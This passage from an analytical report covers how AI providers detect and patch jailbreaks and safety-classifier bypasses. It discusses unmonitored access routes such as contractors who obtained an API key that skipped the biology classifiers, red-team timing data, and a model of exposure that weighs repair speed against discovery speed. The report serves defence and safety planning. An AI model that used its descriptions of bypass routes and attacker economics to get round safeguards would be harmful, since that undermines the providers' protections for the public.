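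This is reassuring, but the sample was small where misuse would have been easiest to hide. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors, where harmful questions would look like part of the work. By subtraction, 378 of the flagged conversations came from red-teaming exercises. If the 30 that staff read came from that group, finding no misuse in them would still be compatible with up to about 34 cases among the 378. The review also relied on the Claude model to flag harmful conversations.

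Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar problems it does not know about are more likely to exist. Thezvi agrees that these unknown problems are the main worry, and adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak that gets through them.

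The same platforms have already had another incident. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

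More jailbreak tests would not have found either problem, because nobody was sending tests through those routes. A provider needs a way to discover routes missing from its list. It could compare two independent counts: how many requests the computers running the model answer, and how many the classifiers check. If the model answers 50 million requests in a day and the classifiers check 49.6 million, the provider should investigate the other 400,000. That is roughly the daily average for the contractor traffic, so this comparison might have exposed the gap within days. The count of answered requests would have to come from a system that no flag can turn off.

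Some checks will be missing for good reason. For example, Anthropic exempts certain life-science and government users from its classifiers. The provider should keep a list of exemptions, with an owner and an expiry date for each, and investigate any unchecked traffic not covered by the list.

The provider should also run its final tests on the live products. OpenAI notes that most of the results in its GPT-5.5 card come from tests outside the live service. Such tests are safer and easier to repeat, but they can't show whether the new classifier is switched on in the live service.

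### Keeping the tests for later updates

Once a patch has passed, the provider should add the bypass, the variants, the software that made them and the harmless requests to its regression tests. The collection is valuable to thieves, so only the people and systems that run the tests should have access to it.

A large collection of old bypasses will produce false alarms. Suppose it contains 1,000, each of which still works one time in a thousand. Each run will average one success even if nothing has changed. The team will waste a lot of time if it treats every success as an emergency, but it will miss a real failure if it gets used to ignoring them. To tell the two apart, it can resend each successful prompt 20 times. A bypass that works one time in a thousand has only a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once in those 20 tries, while one that now works half the time is almost certain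 to.

A fixed set of jailbreak tests gives less assurance over time. Fang and colleagues say the gap between such a set and the attacks in circulation grows because researchers keep publishing new methods. They cite one collection of 258 papers about jailbreaks from 2022 to 2024.

Developers also retire tests that have become too easy. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its main jailbreak test with one that uses longer conversations, in which a simulated attacker adapts to the model's replies. A harder test is more informative about current attacks, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. If a model scored 98 percent on last year's test and 85 percent on this year's, the drop may be due to a weaker model or a harder test.

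Fang and colleagues treat a success rate as the joint result of the harmful requests, the model, the grader and the test procedure. They cite two published methods with reported success rates of 82.2 and 88.0 percent. The tests used different requests, target models and procedures, so the figures do not show which method is more effective.

Repeating a test carefully can still give a different result. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 methods, their results typically differed from those in the original papers by 5.7 percentage points, and single results were up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher. The average difference was 0.26 points because the higher and lower results mostly cancelled out. If one team measures a success rate of 12 percent before a patch and another measures 7 percent afterwards, the patch may therefore have done nothing.

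A provider can keep its results comparable by numbering each version of its test collection and changing the collection only at set times. When it adds new methods, it should run both the old and new collections on the same version of its system. The old collection shows whether earlier fixes still hold, and the new one shows how the system handles attacks that the system's developers had not seen. Fang and colleagues propose a similar approach for public tests, with numbered releases and regression tests that preserve comparisons over time.

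## Setting the speed of the patch cycle

A full retest takes time, and attackers can keep using a bypass until the fix goes live. How fast a provider must work depends on how serious the bypass is and how soon attackers will find the next one.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose the cooks find a way to get dessert recipes out of the hospital's chatbot, and it works for 5 days before the kitchen blocks it. The cooks then take 30 days to find another. If this cycle repeats, the chatbot is exposed for 5 days out of every 35, or about 14 percent of the time.

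In general, if a bypass stays open for *F* days on average, and attackers find the next one *D* days after the fix, then

share of time exposed = *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Now suppose that one cook automates the search and cuts *D* from 30 days to 2. The chatbot is then exposed for 5 days out of every 7, or 71 percent of the time, even though the kitchen works as fast as before. To hold exposure at 10 percent, the kitchen would have to fix each bypass in

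2 × 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.22 days,

which is about five hours.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model rests on strong assumptions, including that the provider learns of each bypass immediately. If the kitchen takes 10 days to discover a bypass and 5 more to fix it, *F* is 15 days, and exposure with *D* at 30 is 33 percent. Halving the repair time would reduce exposure to 29 percent, while halving the discovery time would reduce it to 25 percent. A provider that is slow to discover bypasses should therefore speed up discovery first.

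The model also assumes that only one bypass is open at a time. Real attackers keep searching while an old bypass still works. If new bypasses turn up at random, one every *D* days on average, the share of time with at least one open is

1 − e<sup>−*F*/*D*</sup>.

With *F* at 5 days, this gives 15 percent when *D* is 30 and 92 percent when *D* is 2. The result for the five-hour target hardly changes, because bypasses that last only five hours seldom overlap.

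### How fast providers fix bypasses

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic forecast that there would be highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks on at most one day in five to ten. In the model, this is an exposure of at most 10 to 20 percent. "Publicly known" meant that anyone could easily find the jailbreak with an internet search. The published report gives reasons for the forecast but no calculation.

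According to the same report, Anthropic could often adjust its classifiers to stop a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but an attack that revealed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix. The report also set a 30-day limit for investigating and correcting anything that seriously weakened its case for the safeguards. The table shows how long the gap between jailbreaks would have to be for the forecast to hold.

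| Time a jailbreak stays open | Gap needed for 20 percent exposure | Gap needed for 10 percent exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days |
| 10 days | 40 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 120 days | 270 days |
| 60 days | 240 days | 540 days |

The forecast therefore allowed for a public jailbreak every week or two if Anthropic could fix each one in a day, but only about one a year if fixes took two months.

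The results for public jailbreaks were better than the forecast. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Private ones had taken longer to fix than it hoped, and it was still working on the most recent. It did not say how long the repairs took. Jailbreaks are less dangerous while they stay private, but slow repairs would matter a great deal if one leaked.

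Anthropic said it would return to repair times in its next risk report, which came out in August. Neither thezvi's commentary on that report nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, mentions newer times for fixing jailbreaks, so they do not settle whether Anthropic has become faster. The second commentary does describe repairs to a related system, the software that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. A tester from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking this software and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had patched by the time of the report.

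Building a patch may take little of the total time. In 2025, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it sometimes took days. At that speed, a provider with a five-hour target would have roughly three hours left to confirm the report, choose a fix and release it on every product. If its releases take days, training the classifier faster will barely shorten the cycle.

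Companies that handle software flaws face similar pressure. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious software flaws and to 45 for all others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the window was shortened because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. In the model's terms, *D* is falling, so *F* has to fall too.

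### How long experts take to find a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute has published some of the best evidence on how hard jailbreaks are to find. The 2025 figures in this table come from Davies, who leads the institute's red team, and the 2026 figures come from CNAS.

| Model | Time the Institute needed |
|---|---|
| Older of two models compared in 2025 | About 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public |
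| Model released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Within 6 hours, for a universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Hours for a single reply, days for long agent tasks |

The first two rows show a 40-fold increase. The later rows do not show that progress has stopped, because the Institute tested different models and its times vary widely with the topic and the provider. Davies, who called the measure "pretty rough", reported that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

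CNAS argues that a new generation of automated attacks made jailbreaks easier to find in 2026. If the Institute has much better tools but still needs about as long to find a jailbreak, the defences must have improved too.

An expert's search time is also different from *D*, which depends on how many people are searching. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, then

*D* = *H* / *W*,

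where *H* is the average number of hours of searching for each bypass found, and *W* is the number of hours that all attackers together spend searching each day. If *H* is 600 hours and attackers put in 20 hours a day, they find a new bypass every 30 days. If they run software that does the equivalent of 300 hours of searching a day, they find one every 2 days. That gap is plausible for well-resourced attackers, since Anthropic's automated red team needed only 24 to 48 hours in the October 2026 comparison.

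*H* has to include the hours of people who found nothing. The four people who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's public challenge spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, but hundreds of others tried and found none, so the total effort per jailbreak was much higher.

### Why a broader fix can beat a faster one

Exposure depends only on the ratio of *F* to *D*, so doubling the time attackers need to find the next bypass reduces exposure as much as halving the time the current one stays open. The two improvements affect the provider's workload differently.

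| Change | *F* | *D* | Time exposed | Patches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 30 days | 14% | 10 |
| Fix twice as fast | 2.5 days | 30 days | 8% | 11 |
| Make the next bypass twice as hard to find | 5 days | 60 days | 8% | 6 |
| Broader fix that takes longer | 8 days | 60 days | 12% | 5 |

The broader fix in the last row leaves each bypass open for three more days, but it reduces exposure and halves the number of patches. Fewer patches also mean fewer rounds of testing and fewer chances of blocking more honest users. In this model, a slower fix is worthwhile whenever it increases *D* by a larger proportion than *F*.

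*F* also has a lower limit, because somebody has to reproduce the bypass and test the fix, but *D* has no such limit. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested. By the same reasoning as for a clean test run, *H* was probably at least 570 hours. Attackers who searched for 20 hours a day would then need at least 28 days on average, though attackers with better tools would get more done in each hour.

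Even a patch built from known attacks can increase *D*. In 2025, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half, and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, a 20-fold reduction. If attackers then needed 20 times as long to find a new bypass, a gap of 2 days would become 40, and with *F* at 5 days, exposure would fall from 71 percent to 11 percent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the people who wrote the later prompts were not trying to beat the new classifier.

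### When to patch at once and when to bundle

Bundling means saving several fixes for one release. It spares the provider repeated testing and lets the team measure the fixes' combined side effects. But it increases *F*, because finished fixes have to wait.

A provider can compare the harm of waiting with the burden of an extra release. Suppose the next scheduled release is 6 days away, and the staff time and disruption to users from an extra one would be equivalent to 8 units of harm. As in the earlier ranking example, a CJS-2 bypass does 1 unit of harm a day and a CJS-3 bypass does 5. The CJS-2 bypass would do 6 units of harm before the scheduled release, so its fix should wait. The CJS-3 bypass would do 30 units in that time, so the provider should patch it at once.

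The same costs determine how often to schedule releases. If a release costs *C*, attackers find *a* bypasses a day, and each does *h* units of harm a day, the interval with the lowest total cost is

√(2*C* / (*a* × *h*)).

If *C* is 8, one CJS-2 bypass appears every 4 days, and each causes 1 unit of harm a day, the best interval is 8 days. If automation quadruples the rate to one bypass a day, the best interval falls to 4 days. The provider should then release twice as often, and each release will contain twice as many fixes.

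These calculations depend on estimates of harm, which can change overnight. A bypass that one researcher reported in confidence may be able to wait for the next release. The provider should patch at once if the bypass then appears on a public forum, if the provider's logs show several unconnected accounts using it, or if a single answer could do serious damage, as a working software exploit might.

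### Limiting use while a fix is pending

Banning accounts can reduce how much attackers use a bypass, even though it does not close the bypass. Suppose a bypass stays open for 5 days, and the provider bans an attacker at the end of the first day. The attacker needs 2 days to get a new account, uses the bypass on the fourth day, and then loses that account too. The attacker gets 2 days of use instead of 5. With *D* at 30 days, this attacker can use a bypass 6 percent of the time, although one is open 14 percent of the time.

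The delay may be shorter for organised attackers. Those behind the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, for example, had a second pool of accounts. But most people who copy a jailbreak from a forum do not have thousands of spare accounts. Bans also interrupt the search for the next bypass, which reduces *W* and so increases *D*.

While a fix is pending, the provider can search for accounts that use the known bypass. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks that used hijacked accounts or stolen keys only by comparing many requests over time. When the attacker is using a customer's account or key, the provider should replace the key and warn the customer instead of just banning the account.

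### What haste costs

A quick patch may block more honest users. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the process that reduced successful attacks 20-fold also increased false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought it could probably correct this by generating more harmless biology examples for training. A provider in a hurry might skip that step, leaving biologists with the extra refusals until the next update.

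Skipping tests often reduces exposure very little. If a fix takes 5 days and the next bypass appears 30 days after the fix, leaving out a two-hour evaluation only reduces the share of time the system is exposed from 14.3 to 14.1 percent. The provider would do better to look for delays in approving and releasing the patch. With a five-hour target, the same two hours would be 40 percent of the available time, so the provider would be much more tempted to skip the evaluation.

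An untested patch may also fail, and then the team has to start again. Suppose a careful fix takes 5 days and fails 5 percent of the time, while a hasty one takes 4 days and fails 30 percent of the time. If each failure means repeating the whole process, the average time to a working fix is

5 / 0.95 = 5.3 days

for the careful approach, and

4 / 0.70 = 5.7 days

for the hasty one. The hasty team also spends some of that time believing that it has closed the bypass. Outside testers cannot always correct such a mistake, as when a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

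A provider can save time without skipping the tests by running the new classifier on live traffic for an hour, only recording what it would block. On a service with ten million requests a day, that hour covers about 400,000 requests, enough to reveal a large increase in false positives.

### Whether patching single bypasses is futile

The case against patching bypasses one at a time starts with the fact that models learn only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. According to CNAS, better data can sharpen this boundary, but no model gets it right everywhere, so there will always be bypasses left to find. The Institute had jailbroken every model it tested, and Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. In the exposure model, as *D* approaches zero, exposure approaches 100 percent for any realistic repair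 time. On this view, repeated patches annoy honest users and never keep out a determined attacker.

CNAS argues that providers can in practice make attacks much harder, and cites the 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. Davies attributes the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better than less capable ones, so a provider could not rely on its next model to make up for a lack of work on safeguards.

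Attackers can also face more work after a jailbreak first succeeds. In Anthropic's public challenge, even people who had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active work to get the last one. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader that scored their answers against a list of correct details. Real attackers seldom have such a grader. If a patch blocks their jailbreak halfway through, they have to repeat much of this work.

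How much an attacker loses depends on what they want. The next table assumes that each bypass stays open for 5 days and that the attacker gets every new bypass as soon as it exists.

| | Next bypass after 30 days | Next bypass after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time exposed | 14% | 71% |
| Average wait to get one answer | 13 days | 7 hours |
| Time to get 30 days of help | About 210 days | About 42 days |

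An attacker who needs only one answer loses less than two weeks in the first column and a few hours in the second, so the argument that patching is futile is largely right for this attacker. Someone who needs help throughout a long project loses about six months in the first column, and the provider has all that time to notice the account. Automation reduces this delay to 12 days, so patching at the same speed achieves much less than it used to.

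The table also assumes an unusually capable attacker, but many people can only copy what others have posted. Patches that make each bypass take more effort and stop working sooner therefore reduce harm, even if a few experts can always find another. The objection is strongest against patches that block one wording but leave the method working, so a provider that sees the same method return after every patch should work on a broader fix instead.
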